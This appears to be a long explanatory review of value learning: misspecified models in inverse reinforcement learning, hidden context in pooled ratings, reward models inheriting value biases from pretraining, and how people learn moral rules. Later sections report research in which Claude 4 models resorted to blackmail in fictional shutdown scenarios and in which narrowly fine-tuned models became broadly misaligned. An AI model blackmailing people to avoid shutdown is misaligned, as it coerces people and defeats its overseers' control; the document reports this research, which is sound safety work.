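The first condition is the most important because it limits how far the learner's answer can be from the truth. The second applies the same limit when the learner's model is correct, and the third prevents the learner from observing behaviour that its model rules out. The fourth only restricts the word "misspecification" to models that are wrong.

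The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs lie near 0.5, so a guarantee that the learned reward function is within 0.5 of the true one is very weak. If the distance is small, optimising the wrong reward function is guaranteed to lose only a small share of the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies.

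An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), worked out which errors each model of human choice tolerates if the learner has to rank policies exactly right, or at least identify the best ones.

| Assumed model | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | none | none |
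| Boltzmann | any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | some, but they have no simple description | a wrong α only |

The Boltzmann model works well in the middle column. Ana may slip because she is tired, distracted or curious, and the assistant will still find her best policy, as long as she picks the better dessert more often than the worse one on every kind of evening. She doesn't meet this condition on Fridays if fruit is better for her by her own values, because she chooses the cake every Friday. The assistant then concludes that cake is better on Fridays. The model therefore fails on regular lapses, which are probably the ones she would most like help with.

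A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this to people who are slightly mistaken about their goal and so act on a reward function close to the true one. The learned rewards then transfer to new environments about as well as the people's own behaviour would. This is reassuring about such small mistakes, but it assumes that a single reward function close to the true one explains everything the person does.

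A learner with a badly wrong model of human choice may show no sign of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the reward implied by a model stays well defined even when people don't choose as the model describes, though it need not be the reward they have.

### How a small error can reverse the answer

In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor (γ) does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would lead to one. However small the error in γ, the distance between the true and the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 or more in any environment where actions make a difference. The result covers all three standard models, and probably almost any other model that discounts in the same way.

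At Ana's true discount factor of 0.9, cake has a long-run value of −0.8. An assistant that assumes 0.89 sees how often she eats cake and looks for rewards that give −0.8 at 0.89. One solution is −89.8 tonight and +100 tomorrow, because −89.8 + 0.89 × 100 = −0.8. If the assistant then learns her true discount factor and keeps these rewards, it will value cake at −89.8 + 0.9 × 100 = +0.2 and start ordering it. Other solutions have even larger rewards, and when the rewards are large enough, a tiny error in the discount factor outweighs everything else.

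Errors of this size are hard to avoid, since studies of how people discount the future give widely varying estimates. A slightly wrong belief about the results of actions can do the same damage. If the assistant thinks the surprise lunch is soup half the time, but it is actually soup 51% of the time, the assistant can fail to detect very large rewards for soup and equally large penalties for curry.

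But these examples also show that the result is weak as a prediction, since nobody believes that cake is worth −89.8 tonight and +100 tomorrow. The theorem allows every reward function, and one bad pair is enough to defeat a guarantee. A learner that favors small rewards would infer values closer to 1 and −2. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount factor no longer affects the best policies if only one kind of step carries reward. Restrictions like this help only if the person's real values satisfy them, and her choices can't show that they do. So the learner needs an assumption about what people plausibly want as well as one about how they choose.

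Skalse and Abate also prove that if a model is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in reward produce only tiny changes in behaviour, then tiny changes in behaviour can correspond to opposite values. Suppose fruit is worth 0.02 more to Ana than cake. With β = 1, she eats fruit on 50.5% of evenings. If cake were worth 0.02 more, she would eat fruit on 49.5%. An error of one percentage point in the record could therefore lead the learner to infer the opposite preference. Considering only large rewards doesn't prevent this, because rewards of 100.02 and 100 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0.02 and 0.

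This result is less alarming than it sounds because the distance ignores the size of rewards. It treats reversing Ana's preference between two desserts as a complete failure, even though she would barely notice getting the wrong one. The result matters more if the learner then pursues the inferred reward much harder than Ana ever did, or if small differences add up.

Skalse and Abate cite a study by Chan, Critch and Dragan that simulated many biases from behavioural psychology. Wrong models of human choice led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved. It seems reasonable to expect this gradual improvement in typical cases, but not to rely on it where a rare exception would do great harm.

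### When one record mixes several people

A model can also fail because the record leaves out something that affected the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context. Their main case is a record of many people's comparisons that doesn't show who made which. The learner fits one utility function to all the comparisons, as if a single, slightly erratic person had made them.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit, and the other 40% prefer B to A by 10 units. Everyone always picks their favourite, so A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model that fits this best has

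*u*(A) − *u*(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

People are still better off with B on average, because A's average advantage over B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. The learner wrongly treats a disagreement between two groups as the hesitation of one person who mildly prefers A.

The error depends on each person always picking their favourite. If people instead chose with Bradley–Terry noise, members of the majority would pick A only 73% of the time, while the minority would almost never pick it. A would then win about 44% of comparisons, and the fit would favour B by about 0.25, because the majority's mistakes would show how weak their preference was. When everyone picks their favourite, the comparisons contain no information about how strong the preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many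 it is given.

The average may not be the right target. Using it requires a common scale on which one person's 10 units outweigh nine other people's single units, and comparisons don't supply that scale. The paper also warns that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But its own example is a good reason to consider how strong preferences are. A chatbot helps American students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poorer families, so training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave it out. This saves the majority a little reading, while some of the minority may never learn how they could afford college.

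With more than two options, the fit follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. This can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70%, and the learner scores B above A. If the developers left out C, A would come first. People who know how the scoring works have a reason to misreport their preferences.

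If the effects of hidden context on different options are independent and follow the same distribution, the fitted ranking generally still matches the ranking by average utility. This assumption is plausible for random moods but much less so for income, which affects people's views of the Pell Grant far more than their views of essay advice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a practical case in a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had compared pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The team tested models trained on these ratings on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings and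 25.1% for one trained on both. No rater had asked for this compromise, which came from mixing answers to two different questions.

Even one person's choices can depend on context that her assistant can't see. If Ana's partner sometimes orders on her account, or if she wants different things at work and at home, the assistant may infer a mix of tastes that no one has.

### Building human mistakes into the model

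If random slips describe people poorly, we can try to model their mistakes better. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in 2015 with their model of the tempted diner and the donut shop. It discounted future rewards roughly hyperbolically, which means that a reward's value falls quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. In one common version, the value of a reward *t* days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + *kt*).

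This fits Ana well. With *k* = 2, Friday's cake is worth 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33 to her on Friday evening, so she eats it. On Monday, when the cake is four days away and the regret five, it is worth 1/9 − 2/11 ≈ −0.07, so she sincerely plans to refuse it. No fixed γ can produce this change of mind, because it shrinks the pleasure and the regret in the same proportion as they move further away.

But a more realistic model of human choice can leave more undetermined about what a person wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when people discount hyperbolically, or in other non-exponential ways, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the policy that is best by their own rewards. Even an assistant that had learned Ana's rewards exactly would need to decide whether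 to follow the plan she made on Monday or her appetite on Friday. That decision requires a normative assumption, which more detail about her psychology doesn't settle.

Other early work dealt with people's attitudes to risk and the options available to them. A learner's error about those options is called choice-set misspecification. If the canteen often runs out of cake before Ana arrives and the assistant doesn't account for this, it will treat every bowl of fruit she takes as a time she resisted cake. Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed in 2020 that such errors are sometimes catastrophic.

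*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer the limits of a person's attention from their behaviour. Its test is a driving task with parked cars, cones and patches of ice. For comparison, the paper also fits a standard learner that assumes people notice everything, and lets it explain the behaviour with an extra reward for crossing ice. This learner could mistake a driver who overlooked the ice for one who likes crossing it.

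Sometimes the person noticed something that the record leaves out. Doctors see and hear things about a patient that nobody enters in the file, so a sensible treatment can look like a mistake. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctors' decisions optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation. The method can't confirm that explanation, because a doctor's bad habit might also look sensible after a small change to the file.

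Standard models assume that people consider all future rewards when they plan, but Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the planning depth vary from moment to moment. They studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. On episodes held out from training, their model correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the road-crossing task and 71.8% in the overtaking task, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method.

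The inferred planning depths were also related to participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that they measure something real about people. But the new model's inferred rewards were consistent with the standard method's. Most of the improvement in prediction seems to have come from a better account of how people plan, and predicting their actions more accurately doesn't show that either method was right about what they wanted.

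## What values does a reward model bring from its pretraining?

A behavioural model connects values to choices, but a learner also needs some idea of what people are likely to value. In the systems that train chatbots, much of this comes from the text a language model learned from before it was trained on any human ratings.

Developers usually make a reward model in three stages. First, they pretrain a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to follow instructions. Finally, they make it output a single score instead of token probabilities and fine-tune it on human comparisons of answers. They use the Bradley–Terry model to adjust it so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones people rejected.

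The last stage, training on comparisons, uses far less data than pretraining and changes the pretrained weights only as far as the comparisons require. When none of the comparisons are relevant to a question, the score depends mostly on what the network learned in pretraining. Pretraining therefore works like a prior over values, although the analogy is loose because nobody specifies a probability for each reward function.

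Pretraining also affects the finished chatbot more directly. When developers train a chatbot to earn high rewards, they usually penalise it for moving far from the base model, the language model they started with. The ideal result is

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(β × reward)

where β sets how much the reward counts. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior. Suppose a base model answers a question with "Love" 80% of the time and "Freedom" 20% of the time, and the reward for "Freedom" is higher by 1. With β = 1, the trained chatbot still answers "Love" about 60% of the time. One might hope that the reward, at least, comes only from the annotators, the people who compared the answers.

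### "Love" and "Freedom"

Reward models keep some of the value biases of the pretrained models they are built from, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. In an earlier study, several of them had used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same comparisons, one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Across the ten models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

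The 2026 study tested whether this pattern holds more widely, using ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Four of the models were based on Gemma and six on Llama, and half the questions asked about the best thing and half about the worst. This time the researchers scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists compiled. They took 263 words from a dictionary of agency, meaning a person's own goals ("success", "capability"), and communion, meaning ties to other people ("friends", "relationships"). They took 2,040 from a dictionary of moral terms.

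In response to the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect sizes were 0.40–0.43, meaning the average ranks differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation. If two bell curves are that far apart, a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time, so the difference is clear but the overlap is large. Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with five and none for Gemma-based models.

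The questions about the worst thing help to separate values from a tendency to rank certain words highly whatever the question. A model that values friendship should rank "friends" high among the best things and low among the worst. The differences in agency and communion reversed in this way, but most of those in the moral dictionary didn't. For example, Llama-based models ranked words for authority higher than Gemma-based models did on both questions, so that result may have little to do with valuing authority.

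The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the language models that the reward models were built on. They compared the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 nouns. They found the pattern both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the pretrained-only versions, which developers had not yet trained on anyone's preferences.

They also ran the formula for training a chatbot backwards. If one model gives a word probability *p* and another gives it *q*, we can treat the second model as a fine-tuned version of the first and work out which reward would have produced the change. With β = 1, the reward is log *q* − log *p*, plus a constant. This exaggerates words that neither model would ever use. A word that goes from one chance in a quadrillion to one in a billion gets 13.8, while a word that goes from 20% to 60% gets only 1.1. The researchers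 therefore multiplied the difference by the word's average probability:

½(*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*)

The second word now scores 0.44, and the first scores almost nothing. In the comparison from the small Gemma model to the small Llama model, "Freedom" scored highest of the roughly 85,000 tokens they share, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

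### Can more comparisons remove the difference?

The ten reward models came from several developers, who may have trained them differently. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. During training, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages".

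| Base models compared | Human comparisons used in training | Gap in agency and communion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | still present, but generally smaller with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | largely closed |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | still present |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team | over 630,000 | still large |

Qwen, Alibaba's model family, favours communion even more strongly than Gemma. When the researchers trained on 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Qwen and the others didn't narrow at all. The models in the last row differ in method as well as data, because their developers added a training term that preserves the network's ability to generate text. That term may also have preserved the network's values, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few for an ordinary reward model.

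A simple calculation suggests why so much data might be necessary. Suppose two learners estimate how often people prefer advice that stresses friendship to advice that stresses independence. One starts as if it had seen 8 out of 10 people prefer friendship, and the other as if 2 out of 10 had. After both see the same *n* comparisons on this question, their estimates differ by 6/(10 + *n*). The gap is 60 percentage points at the start, 30 after ten comparisons and about 5 after a hundred. But comparisons of two recipes or two pieces of code don't count towards *n*. If only one comparison in a thousand bears on friendship and independence, the learners need 100,000 comparisons to get a hundred useful ones.

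Christian and colleagues report that concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method. Murthy's team tracked how language models trade off one value against another during training on human feedback. The choice of base model again had a lasting effect. The gaps between models were largest at the start and narrowed during training but did not close.

The evidence has limits. One-word answers are a small part of what reward models score, although the earlier study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. The controlled runs used only small models and trained a limited set of added parameters instead of the whole network, which may have kept each model closer to its starting point. The researchers infer the effect on chatbots from the highest-scoring words, which is weaker evidence than training chatbots and comparing their advice.

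The method also measures only differences between families of models. If Llama, Gemma and Qwen all learned the same mistaken idea of what people value, their reward models would agree and the test would miss the mistake. The study doesn't include a survey of what the annotators consider the greatest thing ever. If the gap between two reward models closes, the comparisons have outweighed the difference between their base models, but both reward models could still differ from what the annotators value.

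### What the annotators never said

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot whether she should keep to her diet at her mother's birthday party. Two companies have trained reward models on the same annotators' comparisons, none of which was about diets or parties. The reward model built on a base model that favours communion gives a higher score to advice to share the cake, while the one built on a base model that favours agency gives a higher score to advice to stick to her diet.

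The companies couldn't solve this problem by skipping pretraining, because a network that started from random settings would have to learn from the comparisons alone what a birthday is, what a diet is for and why a mother might be hurt. Pretraining supplies this knowledge, so an annotator's preference for a kind answer about a funeral can affect the score of an answer about a wedding. But the same network also brings a tendency to rank family above independence, or the reverse. Developers can't remove that tendency and keep the knowledge just by choosing a smaller prior.

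Developers can choose a different base model, and Christian and colleagues conclude that this choice is a decision about values as well as performance. That seems right, but developers would need to know much more about the available models than which words they favor. A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" could lead to good advice for a woman whose family bullies her about food, but bad advice for a woman who is lonely.

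### How a narrow lesson spreads

The prior also affects what a network learns from the new examples. The clearest evidence comes from chatbots, not reward models, but both are fine-tuned language models. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for example by stating that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

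How often misaligned answers appear depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original experiments found them in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. What the model generalised therefore seems to have depended on what the code implied about its author.

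Harmless examples can have a similar effect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, cite work in which training on unpopular tastes produced emergent misalignment, and their own data include a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted answers caused some too. Part of the effect may therefore be forgetting, where any new training wears away some of the earlier safety training.

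A network trained to give bad financial advice may learn to misbehave in general because that solution is easier to reach than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Soligo and others that found it easier by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by training a model on risky financial advice with several different learning schedules. No schedule produced clearly better behaviour on other topics without also making the model learn the financial advice less well. The search was limited because they changed only the schedule.

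The result resembles an ordinary preference for simple rules. "Give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else", if the network already has a concept of bad advice. Which rule is simpler depends on the concepts the learner starts with, as with "green" and "grue".

Nadaf looked for such a concept inside a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same answers twice, introducing the speaker as reckless in one case and careful in the other, so any difference in the network's internal activity came from the description. This difference was similar in four unrelated subjects, including code and sport. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking this pattern of activity, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. When he added the pattern to a model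 that had not been fine-tuned on bad advice, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

These are large effects, but blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson, so the experiment doesn't show how to teach the lesson without the pattern. It also used only one model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, so the concept may come from that training instead of pretraining. When Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as educational, the educational version produced at least as many misaligned answers, contrary to the original finding.

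Li, Dai and colleagues dispute the idea that the model adopts an evil character. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each of 822 test questions was to the training examples. The closer a question was to the training examples, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. A model they had only instructed to play an evil character showed no such trend. Rewriting the training data in a different format, for example medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average without changing the content.

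The two explanations are hard to compare because they rest on different models and data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds this problem throughout this research and considers the reason for the broad spread an open question. But in both explanations, structure that exists before the harmful training helps determine how its effects spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested the role of pretraining directly in a small artificial world, by varying how much of the misaligned version of the tasks a model saw during pretraining. For a hard task, more exposure raised the later spread, relative to misalignment on the trained task, from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, it made little difference.

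A reward model for Ana could generalise similarly. After a few comparisons in which she rejects meat, it might raise its scores for answers that assume she wants to avoid leather shoes, worries about the climate and votes for a particular party. Some of these guesses might be right, but all of them would come from what the network had learned about people who don't eat meat.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

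The AI company Anthropic had the opposite problem, good behaviour that didn't spread far enough. Its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which was almost entirely chat and had few examples of a model acting on its own with software tools. They argue that in such situations the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI, probably in part from science fiction. Their evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

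Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included thoughtful ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. A dataset of 3 million tokens, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, reduced misbehaviour as much as the larger dataset of 85 million tokens. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

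Underdetermination is one possible explanation. An example in which an AI declines to blackmail someone fits the rules "respect people's privacy", "obey the company" and "behave well in stories about blackmail". Stating the AI's reasons eliminates some of these rules, so the model has less need to rely on its prior. The advice examples had another advantage, because a rule about blackmail scenarios doesn't explain them.

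Anthropic's researchers also tried to change the prior itself by training models on documents about the principles the company wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In smaller experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can adopt different values after identical alignment training if they were first trained on different documents about their intended values. This is close to a controlled test of the argument about priors, because only the earlier documents differ while the examples of good behaviour stay the same.

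These successes don't mean that developers can predict what a model will learn. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

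In one failed attempt, they used the reward model from Claude's own training to select good examples of an AI resisting temptation. The selected examples reduced misbehaviour even less than those that had brought it down to 15%. They think the reward model's scores couldn't make up for what Claude's training lacked because the reward model, like Claude, had a poor grasp of how an AI should behave in that setting.

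## Can the necessary assumptions be learned?

Language models get many of their assumptions about people from text, and children get many of theirs from the adults around them. If a value learner could do the same, nobody would have to choose its assumptions by hand. But the no-free-lunch theorems apply to this kind of learning too, so the learner has to start with some assumptions, though it may be able to start with far fewer than it ends up with.

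### Marbles and food rules

Nelson Goodman, who invented grue, also described how a learner can use one inference to make the next. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. One marble is normally weak evidence about a whole bag, but they can conclude that the rest are black too, because every earlier bag held only one colour. Goodman called a belief like "each bag holds marbles of one colour" an overhypothesis. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) use the word in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* for any abstract knowledge that determines which more specific hypotheses a learner considers.

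Their model learns at two levels at once. At the lower level, it estimates the mix of colours in each bag. At the upper level, it estimates two numbers that describe bags in general. The first, β, is the average share of black marbles across all the bags. The second, α, is small if each bag is nearly uniform and large if all bags have about the same mix. If the learner knows both numbers and draws one black marble from a new bag, then

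P(next marble is black) = (αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

An assistant can treat people's food choices like marbles in a bag. Suppose its users refuse 20% of meat dishes and 20% of spicy dishes. Meat refusals come almost entirely from people who never eat meat (α = 0.05), while nearly everyone turns down a spicy dish now and then (α = 20). If Ana refuses one meat dish, the estimated chance that she will refuse the next rises from 20% to 96%. If she refuses one spicy dish, it rises only to 24%. The estimates differ because the assistant has learned from other people that refusing meat usually reflects a rule.

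People make similar inferences. In a 1983 study by Richard Nisbett and others, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar island tribe. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, often explaining that weight varies within a tribe while skin colour does not. Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 members of each of 20 tribes. Given one brown-skinned member of a new tribe, the model estimated that 99% of the tribe had brown skin. A version with α fixed at 1 and β at 0.5 estimated 75% for both brown skin and obesity, because the data on earlier tribes did not affect its estimates for new ones.

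Very young children can learn overhypotheses too. In an experiment that Kemp and colleagues modelled, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for four invented kinds of object. They saw two examples of each kind, which had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. The researchers then named a new object and asked for another of the same kind. From three objects, the children picked the one with the matching shape 70% of the time (65% in a replication). Children don't normally do this even at 19 months.

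A learner needs at least two examples of a kind to learn whether examples of that kind are alike. With 64 marbles to observe, the model learned most about whether bags are uniform from two marbles in each of 32 bags, and nothing from one marble in each of 64. The same applies to datasets that mix many people's choices. If option A wins 60% of comparisons, the total doesn't show whether 60% of people always prefer A or each person has a 60% chance of choosing A each time. Asking each person twice would distinguish the two cases. People with firm preferences would give the same answer both times, while people choosing by chance would repeat their answer only 52% of the time.

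### What three examples can show

A learner can also get more from each example if it knows how someone chose the examples. Suppose a child is considering two rules. The narrow rule forbids 4 acts, and the wide rule forbids those 4 and 12 others. An adult points out three violations, all of which fall under both rules. If the adult draws each example at random from the acts that the true rule forbids, then

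P(these examples | narrow rule) = (1/4)³ = 1/64

P(these examples | wide rule) = (1/16)³ = 1/4,096

The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by (16/4)³ = 64 to 1. In general, *n* examples that fit both rules favour the narrow one by (size of wide rule / size of narrow rule)ⁿ to 1. Psychologists call this the size principle. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates it with a friend who picks a die with 6 to 10 sides, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than 5. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but the rolls favour the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by about 459 to 1.

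Children seem to learn words this way. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes a study of three- and four-year-olds who heard a new word. Those who heard it applied to one Dalmatian extended it to dogs in general, while those who heard it applied to three used it only for Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", it would be unlikely for all three examples to be Dalmatians.

The ratio of 64 to 1 depends on how we assume the adult chose the examples. If the adult had instead picked three acts at random from everything a child might do, and then said whether each was forbidden, both rules would have predicted the same answers, so the examples would not have favoured either rule. In the same way, if the canteen decided what to offer Ana, her record can't separate the eight rules that fit it.

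Suppose instead that Ana says she likes vegetable curry, lentil soup and cold chilli noodles. The no-meat rule covers four kinds of meal, and the hypothesis that she likes everything covers eight. If her examples are a random sample of what she likes, they favour the no-meat rule by 8 to 1. But a rule limited to meatless meals that are spicy or hot covers only the three kinds she named, so the examples favour it over the no-meat rule by (4/3)³, or about 2.4 to 1. An assistant that relied only on the size principle would always prefer a rule that covers nothing beyond the examples. It also needs a prior against such rules, which it could learn from other people's diets.

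### Experiments on moral rules

Many moral rules forbid people from causing something but don't forbid them from allowing it. For example, people mustn't steal, but they don't have to prevent every theft. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues use the size principle to explain how people learn such distinctions. A rule against stealing covers fewer cases than a rule against stealing or allowing theft, so a child who hears adults criticise only thieves has evidence for the narrower rule. In their experiments, summarised in *Learning social rules* (2016), participants who saw examples of someone causing an outcome extended the rule to other acts with similar outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent such outcomes.

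In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants needed only one example to infer that a rule was about acts. The size principle alone doesn't explain this. If a wider rule covers twice as many cases as the act-based rule, one example favours the act-based rule by only 2 to 1. The participants probably already expected rules to be about acts, and Ayars and Nichols suggest that they had learned this from the many such rules they knew.

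Three studies support this explanation. In the first, some participants learned three rules against causing an outcome, and others learned three rules that also forbade allowing it. The second group was more likely to think a new rule forbade allowing an outcome. In the second study, three rules of this kind had more effect than one. In the third, participants who had read laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents. These results show that a few examples can change adults' expectations about rules. They don't show that the original expectation was learned, since people might be able to revise an innate expectation just as easily.

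Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied how people decide who a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, in most cases divided into two groups called Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers from one group, heard that each was breaking a rule, and judged whether other individuals were breaking it too. The experiment varied the size of the group the four came from. The last column of the table applies the size principle to the number of ribbon-wearers.

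| Group's share of the island | Judged that the rule covered only that group | Judged that it covered everyone, including a visitor | Odds for the narrow rule by the size principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 24% | 625 to 1 |
| 50% | 45% | 37% | 16 to 1 |
| 80% | 43% | 44% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 100% | 19% | 71% | 1 to 1 |

The smaller the group, the more often people concluded that the rule applied only to its members. A general tendency to think in terms of groups can't explain the difference between the 20% and 80% conditions, because both conditions had the same two named groups. In a second study, with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds also took group size into account, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone.

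But people responded to group size much less strongly than the size principle implies. If both rules were equally probable beforehand, odds of 625 to 1 would make the narrow rule 99.8% probable. Participants chose it in only 54% of the trials that the researchers could interpret. The participants may have expected rules to apply to everyone, or doubted that the examples were random.

That doubt is often reasonable outside the laboratory. If a store guard watches only Mexican customers, every shoplifter he catches will be Mexican. Someone who treats those cases as a random sample of shoplifters will learn a prejudice from accurate observations.

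Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, apply learning at several levels to values themselves. They simulated a society of 20 agents who gave different weights to six principles, such as favouring relatives, favouring their own group and caring about everyone. The learner observed them trading one individual's welfare against another's. It estimated each agent's weights and the average weights in each group, so what it learned about one member helped it estimate the next member's weights. It mostly observed its own relatives and group, so it learned their values quickly but remained uncertain about the other group's values. That is better than confidently assuming that everyone shares its relatives' values.

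The learner needed several assumptions to do this. The simulation gave the learner the list of principles, along with who was related to whom and who belonged to which group. The learner also assumed that people choose roughly rationally, so it didn't have to work out which choices were mistakes.

### Is some moral knowledge innate?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children have too little evidence to learn their language without an innate faculty. Philosophers call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) explain that such a faculty would account for how children acquire language without teaching, even when what they hear is impoverished.

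John Mikhail makes a similar argument about morality. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. Most also think it is wrong to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley and save the same five. These judgements fit the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm used as a means as worse than equal harm that is a side effect. A child who follows this doctrine must distinguish means from side effects, but parents rarely explain the difference. Partington and colleagues cite research on recorded conversations in which young children seldom received explicit moral instruction, and that instruction was typically "no!" or "don't!" Mikhail concludes that people have an innate moral faculty.

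Lopez replies that ordinary experience may contain enough evidence if children are good at statistical inference. An adult may scold a child more for taking a friend's cookie than for failing to share one, which is evidence that acts matter more than omissions. May describes how Nichols extends the size principle to double effect. Harms that people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so examples that all involve intended harm favour the narrower rule, which prohibits only intended harm.

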